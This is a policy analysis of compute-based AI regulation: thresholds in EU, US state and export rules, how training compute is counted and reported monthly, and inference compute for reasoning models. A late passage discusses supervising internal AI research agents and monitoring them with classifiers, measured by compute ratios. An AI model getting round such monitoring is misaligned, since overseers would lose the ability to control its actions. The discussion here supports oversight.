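In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the most advanced models had been trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold therefore covered the leading models of the time, while the American one was higher than the training compute of any model a company had officially reported. Heim and Koessler also estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued, the range would be roughly 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 by December 2026, far above the EU's threshold and somewhat above the American one.

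Legislators have good reasons to raise a threshold over time. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies fall under rules written for the largest. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling every 2.1 years in the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips. At that rate, the $70 million training run of 2024 would cost a little over $30 million by the end of 2026. Experience may also show that models just above the old threshold are fairly harmless.

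Better algorithms get the same capabilities from less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler don't think it's obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold, and they add that the answer depends on how well society adapts to existing AI capabilities.

In WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, opponents of the Illinois bill argue that smaller companies building on open-source models could fall within the definition of a frontier developer, and that $500 million in revenue would come to seem modest as the industry grew. The first argument is weak in California and New York, where a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so a firm that uses 10^23 operations to fine-tune a downloaded model isn't covered.

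The Illinois definition lacks that wording and could be read more broadly. Even so, the revenue test would exempt a small company it covered from the quarterly summaries and the audit, though the company would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The complaint about revenue is stronger, because the law fixes the figure in dollars.

The EU can change its threshold most easily, because the Commission can do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, in response to developments such as more efficient algorithms. Heim and Koessler also read the AI Act's comparison with "the most advanced" models as a sign that the threshold should follow the frontier. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature has to make the change.

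A threshold could instead move automatically. For example, a law might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest known model. This would keep attention on the few companies whose models are hardest to predict. But it would also release a model from scrutiny once competitors had trained much larger ones, even though the model would be no safer.

A relative threshold would also need a reliable compute figure for the largest model. The state laws don't require companies to report one, and outside estimates can be badly wrong when companies disclose little. California has told its Department of Technology to consider whether developers can determine before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both would be difficult under a relative threshold unless the leading developers reported their compute totals.

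### The American rule on remote access

The newest American rule to use a measure of computing power is an export control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had proposed quarterly reporting two years earlier, announced the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later (BIS, 2026). It is meant to stop companies from getting around chip export restrictions by renting the chips in data centres abroad.

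An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit also applies across linked data centres that share resources as a single system, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several such sites.

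Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The result is the same for 8-bit operations, because the chip performs twice as many per second and each has half as many bits. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity over number formats in Executive Order 14110's cluster threshold. Twelve million TPP is roughly 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch.

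The limit is very low compared with the training thresholds. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP and almost 11 years to perform 10^26. But the rule limits capacity rather than work done, so a data centre that makes 1,000 H100s available to a Chinese company is over the limit even if the chips are idle for most of the month.

The rule mainly requires licences, customer checks and record-keeping, so it does not produce regular reports on how customers use the chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. The rule can also cover chips already in place if their operator starts to provide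 restricted access. Operators that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

To comply, a data centre must track how much capacity each customer can use, which is much of the information a usage report would need. But that information stays with the operator and exporter unless the government gets it through a licence application or an investigation.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, but shipments to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. These reports are a condition for shipping the chips and don't record how AI developers use them. Malaysia may collect data that is closer to a record of usage. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU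 imports and power use. Power use would give officials a rough idea of how busy the chips were, but not whether they were training a model or serving customers.

None of the laws in the table requires monthly reports of compute use. The most frequent regular reports are the state risk summaries, which are due every three months and don't have to include compute data.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who reports | Interval | Compute data required |
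|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, or a Commission decision | Provider of the model | One notification, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will meet it; documentation on request | Training compute and training time for each model, in the documentation |
| California SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developer | Risk summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | None |
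| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Large frontier developer | Risk summary every three months, or on another agreed schedule; disclosure statement every two years | None listed, though the state can add requirements |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Large frontier developer | Risk summary every three months, or on another agreed schedule; disclosure statement every year; audit every year from 2028 | None listed |
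| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | More than 12 million TPP for companies from embargoed countries or Macau | Exporter or other party transferring the chips, through a licence application | When a transfer or change of use needs a licence | Capacity available to those companies, to decide whether the limit applies |

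## From monthly usage to a threshold: counting rules and a worked ledger

A compute threshold applies to the total for one model, while a usage log covers everything a company's chips did in a given period, so someone has to decide which GPU-hours belong to which model. The chips that trained a model may also have generated some of its training data, trained a larger model for it to learn from, run failed experiments, and tested the finished model. Depending on how these activities are counted, totals for the same model can differ by a factor of more than 20.

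Two documents cover the choices in detail. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how companies should count compute toward the thresholds in the EU's AI Act. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for any law whose duties depend on how much compute a developer used or how much money it spent.

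### What each set of rules counts

In its guidelines, the European Commission asks companies to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute that directly changes the model's parameters, as in pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also includes compute for some work before training, such as generating data. The guidelines list exclusions, which may change as the technology does. Compute used to serve customers after release is not counted.

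Casper and colleagues would have a developer count all the compute it used in the project, whether or not the finished model strictly needed it. The developer could then subtract the compute behind existing resources that anyone can get for free, and compute used only to reduce risks to society. Their main worry is that a narrow definition gives companies a reason to move work outside it. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. DeepSeek trained it partly on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million left out the cost of training R1.

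| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, except work done only to reduce risk |
| Generating private training data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts |
| Generating public training data | Need not count | Exempt if free and already available, but a developer's own recent releases may count |
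| Training a larger model to imitate | Need not count | Counts |
| Training helper models, such as reward models | Need not count | Counts |
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Need not count | Branches count; basic research is a grey area |
| Recomputation to save memory | Need not count | Counts |
| Testing | Need not count if purely diagnostic | Counts, except tests done only to reduce risk |
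| Merged or inherited weights | Count | Count, unless they were already openly available |
| Permitted error | 30% of the reported estimate | Reasonable estimates; regulators could set a margin |

### Distillation and synthetic data

The largest disagreement concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Suppose a student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. One trillion of those tokens came from the developer's own teacher model, which has 200 billion parameters and took 1.11 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The teacher generated 10 trillion tokens, and the engineers discarded nine trillion of them. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating all 10 trillion took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, over three times as much as the student's own training.

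Under the European Commission's rules, the student's total is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU threshold for systemic risk. The discarded text counts because the company had to generate all of it to find the part worth keeping. If the company counted only the text it kept, the total would be 1.6 × 10^24. Under the rules of Casper and colleagues, the company would also add the teacher's training, bringing the total to 1.16 × 10^26, which is more than ten times the EU threshold and above the American one.

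Casper and colleagues credited the Commission's draft with counting teacher models, but the final guidelines exclude them. This is a serious gap, since a student can acquire much of a teacher's ability for a small fraction of the compute. But if the teacher were counted in full, every student of a frontier model would exceed the threshold, even a tiny one built to run on a phone, and the threshold would no longer exclude models that are unlikely to cause harm. A developer can avoid the choice by naming the teacher in its usage report and giving the teacher's total on a separate line. The regulator could then see both that the model was small and that it had learned from a very large one.

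The treatment of public data creates another loophole. The European Commission lets companies leave out the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell from other public text. The developer in the example could therefore publish the teacher's output and perhaps remove 4 × 10^24 FLOP from the student's total. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources but, unlike the EU guidelines, suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within the previous six months.

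A model can have two correct totals under the EU rules. Besides the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a guide to whether a model is "general-purpose". For that lower threshold, companies count only compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters. The student's total is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the general-purpose threshold and 5.2 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk threshold, so a figure for "training compute" doesn't mean much unless the company names the rule it used.

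### Reinforcement learning, failed work and safety work

In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Generating these answers may take most of the chip time. A log that sorts jobs by chip activity would record that time as inference, but it falls under the EU's general rule because it contributes to the model's capabilities. The company needs to label jobs by purpose to get the total right.

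The grader is often a separate reward model. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train that model, but the exclusion doesn't mention the compute used to run it, which probably counts under the general rule. Casper and colleagues would count both.

Failed work is harder to classify. The guidelines exclude research that improves a model only through what people learn from it, and failed data-generation experiments whose results the company discards. But suppose a company runs the final month of a model's training in four versions, each using 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and releases the best. The three rejected versions resemble those failed experiments, but they also resemble the rejected samples in the data example, which count because the company needed them to choose the best one. The guidelines don't clearly settle whether to count the rejected versions, which would add 6 × 10^25 FLOP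 to the model's total.

Casper and colleagues would count the rejected versions. Their approach is harder to apply to general research. If one project leads to a better training method that ten later models use, a regulator would have to decide whether to count the project's compute ten times, divide it among the models, or leave it out. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable in such cases.

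The EU counts the compute used to fine-tune a model to refuse criminal requests, because this changes the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues would exempt such safety work so that a threshold doesn't discourage precautions. The developer would have to justify the exemption in a form an auditor could check, because companies can present capabilities work as safety work. The exemption should seldom decide whether a large model crosses a threshold, because safety work is only part of fine-tuning, and Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually added very little to the total compute.

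### Merged models and changes by other companies

Engineers can combine models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no compute. The European Commission requires the merged model's total to include the compute used to train all the weights that went into it. Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, trains two copies further with 3 × 10^25 each, and then merges them. Each copy has a total of 8 × 10^25, but the merged model has 1.1 × 10^26 and passes the American threshold, even though the merge adds almost nothing to the monthly log. (Counting the shared base twice would give 1.6 × 10^26.)

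The rules also give different totals when a company builds on another developer's open model. Suppose the original model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the company trains it further with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the EU's rule for inherited weights, the total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. Casper and colleagues would count only the new 4 × 10^24 FLOP, though they note that regulators may want a separate rule for open models that had already passed a threshold.

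The EU has a preliminary test for such companies because most changes to a model are too small to justify new duties. As a guide, the European Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this example the share is 44%, so the company has a provider's duties. If the modification had used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the share would be 22% and the company would have none of those duties, even though the combined total would still exceed 10^25 FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now reach a third and says the test is meant mainly for future ones.

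If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training total and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace a third of that total with a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. The teacher in the earlier example took 1.11 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so a third of its total is 3.7 × 10^25, eleven times higher. A company that modified it with 10^25 FLOP would avoid the provider's duties if the developer had published the total, but not if the developer had kept it secret. Smaller companies therefore benefit when large ones disclose their totals.

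### A three-month ledger

In this example of how monthly figures add up, a hypothetical developer has 100,000 H100s, which perform about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP in a 30-day month at 40% utilisation. The developer uses half of the cluster to pre-train a model in month one and 39% in month two, then about a fifth for reinforcement learning on the same model in month three. For illustration, the totals follow the EU's counting rules, although the threshold of 10^26 FLOP is American.

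| Month | GPU-hours for the model | FLOP in the month | Running total | Total if 30% lower | Total if 30% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35.8 million | 5.1 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Two | 28.1 million | 4.0 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.18 × 10^26 |
| Three | 14.0 million | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.11 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.44 × 10^26 |

At the end of month two, the model is 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP short of the threshold. It receives another 2.0 × 10^25 in month three, so it crosses the threshold 45% of the way through the month, on day 14. Training compute falls every month, and the crossing comes in the month with the least. Adding up the monthly figures is consistent with the European Commission's guidelines, under which companies whose number of chips changes during training should apply the hardware formula to each period and sum the results.

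The outcome depends on several of the earlier choices. Under Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training, the total would stop at 9.1 × 10^25 and the model would never cross the threshold. If a tenth of the operations in the ledger were recomputation, leaving them out, as the EU allows, would give 9.99 × 10^25, which is also below the threshold.

The number format matters even more, because the EU rules count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed. If the developer had pre-trained in that format and still reached 40% of peak, the same 35.8 million GPU-hours would have produced 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model would have crossed the threshold at the end of month one.

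A regulator can sometimes rule out a crossing even without a breakdown by model. Heim and colleagues point out that a cloud customer's total compute is an upper limit on what any one of its workloads can have used. A customer with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations, so none of its models could cross the threshold before then. The invented developer's total compute already exceeds 10^26 after the first month, and only a breakdown can show that the model is at half that level.

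### What an error of 30% does

The European Commission lets companies estimate compute by any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report and document their assumptions and uncertainties. If a company assumes 40% utilisation and makes no other errors, the true rate must lie between 28% and 52% for its estimate to qualify. Most large training runs probably fall in that range, but GPT-3 and LaMDA would not have, so a careful company should measure utilisation instead of assuming it.

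If the ledger's figures are 30% too low, the model crosses 10^26 on day 20 of month two. If they are 30% too high, it has reached only 7.8 × 10^25 by the end of month three and would cross on day 18 of month five if training continued at month three's pace. The crossing date can therefore vary by about three months within the permitted error.

By contrast, the model passes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP on day six of month one, when it is receiving 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day. A 30% error moves that date only to day five or day nine. The same percentage error matters much more when a model approaches a threshold slowly, late in its training, than when it passes quickly.

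Monthly errors may partly cancel. If each month's figure were typically off by 30%, independently of the others, the three-month total would typically be off by about 18%. But a company is likely to repeat the same mistake every month, such as using the wrong peak speed, and those errors would not cancel.

With a 30% margin of error, a model is certainly over the American threshold if its reported total is above 1.43 × 10^26 and certainly under it if the total is below 7.7 × 10^25. Between those figures, nobody can be sure. The ledger's model enters this range in month two and is still in it at the end. A company could be tempted to report the most convenient figure in the range, but that would be improper under the EU rules, which require its best judgement. A regulator could remove much of the temptation by requiring notice once the reported total reaches 7.7 × 10^25.

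### When the report arrives

Suppose the developer must file each monthly report within 15 days of the month's end. The model crosses the 10^26 threshold on day 74 of the project. Month three's report, the first to show a total above the threshold, is due on day 105, a month after the crossing. Month two's report shows 9.1 × 10^25 and would be a clear warning, but it isn't due until day 75, the day after the crossing.

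To be useful, the warning has to come from month one's report, filed on day 45. That report shows only 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it also includes planned compute for the next two months, the regulator can add 4.0 × 10^25 and 2.0 × 10^25 and predict the crossing four weeks ahead. A forecast for month two alone would bring the expected total to 9.1 × 10^25, which is still below the threshold. With a 15-day filing delay, monthly reports need to include forecasts for at least two months after the period they cover.

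The delay is worse if the developer gives the whole cluster to one model. The model then passes 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about 29, before the first month is over. When the first report arrives on day 45, the regulator learns that the model crossed the first threshold six weeks ago and the second more than two weeks ago. Larger fleets take less time. At 40% utilisation, a tenth of the capacity that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about 17 days.

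Shorter reporting intervals help when a company approaches the threshold slowly, but they are still too long if it crosses quickly. The AI Act's two-week notice avoids this problem because it can be due before training starts. The European Commission tells companies to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run. A company whose estimate is below the threshold must closely monitor its actual and expected compute use for the rest of the model's life.

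The invented developer might also have planned to stop after pre-training, at 9.1 × 10^25, and decided to add the reinforcement learning only in the middle of month two. Month one's forecast would then have accurately reflected the plan but given no warning. The decision would have to trigger the notice, and under the AI Act a decision like that starts the two-week notification period.

### What a monthly report would need

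The first requirement is an identifier that stays with the model. If the developer renamed the model after month two and restarted the count, its reports would show one model at 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP and another at 2.0 × 10^25, both under the threshold. The European Commission prevents this by treating everything the same provider does after a large pre-training run as development of the same model, before or after release. A developer could therefore assign the identifier at the pre-training run and keep it whenever the product name changes.

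The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed a different rule, under which a developer's later changes could create a "distinct model" if they used more than a third of the compute threshold, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The ledger's model would have become a distinct model about five days into its reinforcement learning. The final rule makes it simpler to keep a running total, but the identifier should also link to any teacher models and merged weights so that a regulator can trace compute that entered the model from other projects.

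Reports also need a monthly figure and a cumulative one, because the cumulative figure isn't always the sum of the model's monthly lines. Suppose researchers used 6 × 10^24 FLOP in month one to produce private training data with no particular model in mind. The company would correctly record this as research. If the ledger's model trains on the data in month two, the model's total rises to 9.7 × 10^25, and it crosses the threshold on day 5 of month three instead of day 14. The report needs a line for compute that the company has reassigned to the model from earlier periods.

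Casper and colleagues offer a good template for the supporting detail. For each activity, the developer would describe what it did and why, explain any reliance on open resources and any claim that the work only reduced risk, justify its estimates, show the calculation, and give the resulting cost and compute. A regulator could use these separate entries to calculate the total under the EU's rules, the broader ones, or a future rule. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such reports would be a burden and could expose sensitive information. A monthly version could be shorter if companies filed the explanations once and updated them only when something changed.

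The cost figures would serve as a check. A developer that buys training data generated by another company's model may not know how much compute went into it, but it knows the price. Human-written data can be very expensive and involve no compute. Casper and colleagues therefore want separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that exceeding either one triggers a law. New York's original act required a developer to exceed both, which made it easier to avoid.

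Companies will have to correct their reports. If the developer later found that utilisation during reinforcement learning was 20% rather than 40%, month three's figure would fall to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would still cross the threshold, but not until day 27. The developer should restate the running total and leave the original figure on record, so a regulator can see whether its corrections always favour the developer.

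The report should also state which version of the counting rules it follows. If the rule on counting teacher models' compute changed, a student model's total could rise twentyfold without any new training. The AI Office's indicative compute threshold for a general-purpose model rose from 10^22 FLOP in the draft guidelines to 10^23 in the final version, within three months. The law firm Orrick, which compares the two texts in *EU Commission* (2025), expects further changes as technology advances. Casper and colleagues want regulators to revisit such standards every three or six months.

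Finally, a monthly system needs companies to give notice immediately when they learn that a model will cross the threshold, and again when it does. The notice could be a single page with the identifier, the estimate, its error range and the method. The EU already asks for an estimate to two significant figures and a description of the method. Companies submit notifications through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

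The threshold determines how many such notices a regulator would receive. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months and that the Commission hadn't committed to raising the threshold. At that level, a regulator can learn little from a notice about whether a model is unusual. The forecast total would be more useful because it shows whether training is expected to stop at 2 × 10^25 FLOP or continue to 10^26.

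## Deployment compute and reasoning models, 2025 to 2026

Neither the EU's threshold nor the American ones count the compute a company uses to serve customers. This omission mattered little while training largely determined what a model could do. Since late 2024, however, developers have sold reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and often do better the longer they work. How well such a model performs depends partly on how much compute it uses for each task, which training totals don't include.

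### How computing longer raises ability

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so the simplest way to use more compute on a question is to generate more tokens. A reasoning model does this by writing out intermediate steps, checking them and trying other approaches. Software can also run a model many times on the same question and pick the best answer, which works well when answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* describes a test of 14 open models in which the reasoning models averaged 543.5 tokens per question and the standard models 37.7.

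*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published in February 2025 by Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, describes the difficulty this creates for AI law. The longer version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), illustrates it with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind built before reasoning models existed. AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a search through possible moves and reached a rating of 5,185, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Without the search, the same network, with the same training compute, had a rating of 3,055.

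For language models, Ord cites estimates that using ten times more inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute, though the gains often level off after a few such increases. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27. This result is very uncertain because the range of estimates is wide. Ten thousand is four tenfold increases, so the low estimate would make the model match one trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American threshold, while the high estimate would make it match one trained with 10^28, a hundred times the threshold.

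Few tasks will get that much compute. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates that an ordinary answer takes about one second on an H100, so an answer using 10,000 times as much compute would take nearly three hours. At about $2 an hour, most people could afford that for one important problem. But ChatGPT users were already sending a billion messages a day when Epoch AI made its estimate. Spending three hours on every message would take well over 100 million H100s, more than 50 times OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Ord therefore expects the largest increases to come first on a small number of important tasks.

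Ord wants governments to keep training thresholds. Models with large training totals also benefit from longer reasoning, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold. Governments could add a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, but this would make a fairly clear rule less clear. Testing models with plenty of inference compute seems better, since it measures the ability that matters. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

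### The pretraining frontier

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) asked what would happen to AI law if larger pre-training runs stopped being the main source of progress. Laws such as the AI Act had benefited in the earlier period because regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from the compute and data that went into it, and had only a few rich companies to watch.

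The "pretraining frontier" is the highest level of ability that companies can reach through larger pre-training runs alone, with the resources available. Caputo thought data was the most likely limit. Leading models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and one estimate put the world's stock of text at around 300 trillion, but companies seemed to be having trouble long before they had used it all. If the leaders stalled at this frontier, other companies would catch up. The leaders would also need fewer of the scarcest chips, which would make it cheaper for newcomers to reach the same level. A compute threshold would then cover many similar companies without showing which of them had got past the frontier.

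Caputo also considered a "return to scale", in which companies find new ways to turn compute into progress. They could let models reason for longer, use models to generate training data, or automate AI research so that using more compute reliably produces more discoveries. This now looks like the better forecast, because companies have adopted these methods while continuing to expand pre-training. On Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), its chief executive announced the start of the company's most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4. Training thresholds therefore still identify very large models, but they don't capture a growing part of what makes those models capable.

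Caputo suggested that the law could count all the compute used in a model's development and deployment. Since companies run closed models in the cloud, cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft could watch for heavy inference. They would report it to the regulator when it exceeded the model's training compute by some amount, unless the use was authorised or the customer was trusted. The regulator could then investigate.

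Caputo acknowledges that the proposal has serious drawbacks. The regulator would have to learn something about what customers were doing, which is more intrusive than checking whether a large training run is under way. The system might also fail technically. If a model can do something dangerous without an extraordinary amount of compute, the regulator can't tell dangerous activity from safe activity by looking for heavy use. Advances in distributed computing also make the monitoring harder. Caputo nevertheless thought some broader form of compute governance would probably be necessary, because using more compute is a fairly reliable way to improve a model.

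### What companies can already measure

None of the main threshold regimes requires a company to report how much inference it runs. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging, non-statutory code for frontier AI, and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. That finding is slightly too strong, because the EU code has a provision on inference compute. Ansari adds that developers can build highly capable systems while staying under training thresholds, and therefore treats the thresholds as a first filter that needs deployment rules alongside it.

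Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference, using product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business. Fifteen rest on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. Two need a few years of integration work, two need more research, and one is speculative. Eight of the 20 could contribute to a compute report:

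| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Possible use in a compute report |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens for each request | Deployable | Monthly totals for each model |
| Counting reasoning and cached tokens separately | Deployable | Compute spent on longer reasoning |
| Recording the region that serves each request | Deployable | Inference by country |
| Linking requests to authenticated accounts | Deployable | Separating customers from internal users |
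| Classifying workloads by the parts of the model they activate | Near-term | Checking what the inference was for |
| Using secure hardware to attest which model ran | Near-term | Confirming the model's identity |
| Cryptographic proof that a stated computation took place | Requires research | Checking a declared workload without seeing the data |
| Measuring energy for each request | Speculative | Checking token counts |

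"Deployable" means only that the underlying technology is in commercial use. The company still produces the numbers, and most of the mechanisms depend on its cooperation. Ansari found none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a state that runs models on its own hardware. The ratings are also largely one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed on five.

The high rating for token counts is convincing, because companies use them to bill customers. No customer checks the counts for internal use, so those may be less complete. The low rating for energy matters less for a monthly report. Companies lack a product that assigns energy to individual requests, but data centres already have power meters, and their monthly readings would give a rough check on the total.

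### What a month of inference adds up to

Suppose a company serves a model with 100 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, each token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. If the model processes 10^15 tokens in a month:

2 × 10^11 FLOP per token × 10^15 tokens = 2 × 10^26 FLOP

That volume is realistic. Google reported in July 2026 that its model APIs were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, or 9.5 × 10^14 in a 30-day month. Epoch AI estimates that recent frontier training used around 10^26 FLOP, so the hypothetical service uses about twice that much every month.

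The monthly total is also twice the American training threshold, but the comparison means very little. Each step of training builds on the last to update one set of parameters, while inference compute is spread over separate tasks. A total of 10^15 tokens amounts to two trillion answers of 500 tokens each, and generating them does not make the model more capable.

Total inference compute mostly measures how much a model is used. A model a tenth of the size that handled ten times as many tokens would have the same total. Unlike training compute, the total also keeps growing for as long as people use the model. A service with a tenth of the example's traffic would pass 10^26 FLOP in five months, even if it did not change.

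Comparing a model's inference compute with its training compute, as Caputo suggested, has a similar problem. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, so inference overtakes training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. If the model in the example trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would reach that point, 45 trillion tokens, in less than a day and a half. A rule based on all of a model's traffic would therefore require a report on every successful product. Applying the rule to individual customers would be more selective, since few of them use that many tokens.

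A dangerous use could be too small to notice in the monthly total. If someone ran a thousand tasks with 10,000 times the usual compute each, together they would use about 10^21 FLOP, or 0.0005% of the month's inference compute.

Converting chip time to FLOP requires a much lower utilisation rate for inference than for training. Epoch AI assumes that chips running inference reach about 10% of their peak speed because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. Its evidence includes the price of running Llama 3.1 405B, an open model. Providers charged an average of $3.50 per million output tokens, but the chips would have cost only 22 cents at full speed. At 10% utilisation, the example requires about 560 million H100-hours a month, or 780,000 chips running continuously. A company that applied a training rate of 40% to the same log would report 8 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the correct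 figure.

Estimating compute from token counts at 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out the extra work of relating each token to the others, which becomes large in long documents. Epoch AI estimated that a 10,000-token document raises the energy for a ChatGPT query from 0.3 to about 2.5 watt-hours, and that a 100,000-token document raises it to almost 40. Caching reduces the work, because the system stores what it has computed for a document and can skip most of that computation the next time. Companies should therefore report chip time and measured utilisation along with token counts.

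### Which kinds of inference bear on risk

Chips run much the same computations whether a model is answering a customer or helping to develop the next one. A single total for inference compute therefore combines activities with very different risks, and a useful report would separate at least four of them.

Serving customers is the most visible use of deployment compute. The amount of compute used this way indicates how widely people use a model and how much damage a shared fault could do, but it is a poor measure of the worst misuse. Ord points out that someone seeking information about biological weapons may need very good performance on only a few tasks. The share of compute going to unusually long tasks would be more informative about such misuse than the total, though most of those tasks would be harmless.

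Internal agents that do AI research probably matter most. They can speed up the development of more capable models, they may run on models that nobody outside the company has tested, and people have to supervise their work. Suppose the company in the example uses another 5 × 10^13 tokens a month for such agents, equal to 5% of its customer traffic. An agent that generates 50 tokens a second continuously produces about 130 million tokens a month, so this is enough for roughly 390,000 agents (fewer if they also read a lot of text). Six times as many tokens would be enough for about 2.3 million agents.

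Generating training data could also let a company greatly improve its best model without anyone outside knowing. The company would let a model reason at length, train a new model to produce the same answers quickly, and repeat the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, through more than a thousand rounds by Ord's estimate. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory make the method work for language models and thought it might stall quickly. The compute would count toward the AI Act's threshold, but Ord notes that the act requires oversight only when the company puts the model on the EU market. A sharp rise in data generation could give regulators an earlier sign of the improvement.

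Companies often run separate classifier models to check the outputs of their main models, and they can use similar systems to monitor their own agents, which should reduce risk. Monitoring has to be judged relative to the activity it covers. If compute for internal agents rises sixfold while compute for monitoring them stays the same, the ratio of monitoring compute to agent compute falls to a sixth of what it was. That would justify asking the company about its oversight, although the oversight may not be weaker, because a small classifier can be better than a large one.

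These categories overlap. A company may later train on an agent's research or a customer's conversation. Classifying such mixed workloads is one of the harder problems in designing a regular report.

### Reporting inference without a threshold

A government could require companies to report inference compute without attaching further duties to any particular amount. It would still have to decide which companies report, but it could base that on revenue or total computing capacity. It would not need to decide how much inference is dangerous. Nobody knows how to do that, and better algorithms would soon make any such threshold obsolete.

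The simplest argument for such reports is that inference uses too much compute to leave out. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about one to four between training and inference compute and predicts that inference's share will grow. At that ratio, a report that covered only training would omit about 80% of the combined total. The paper recommends including inference in any measure of performance. A report can list inference compute separately from training compute. Adding it to the training total would repeat the mistake of comparing the example's 2 × 10^26 FLOP with a training threshold.

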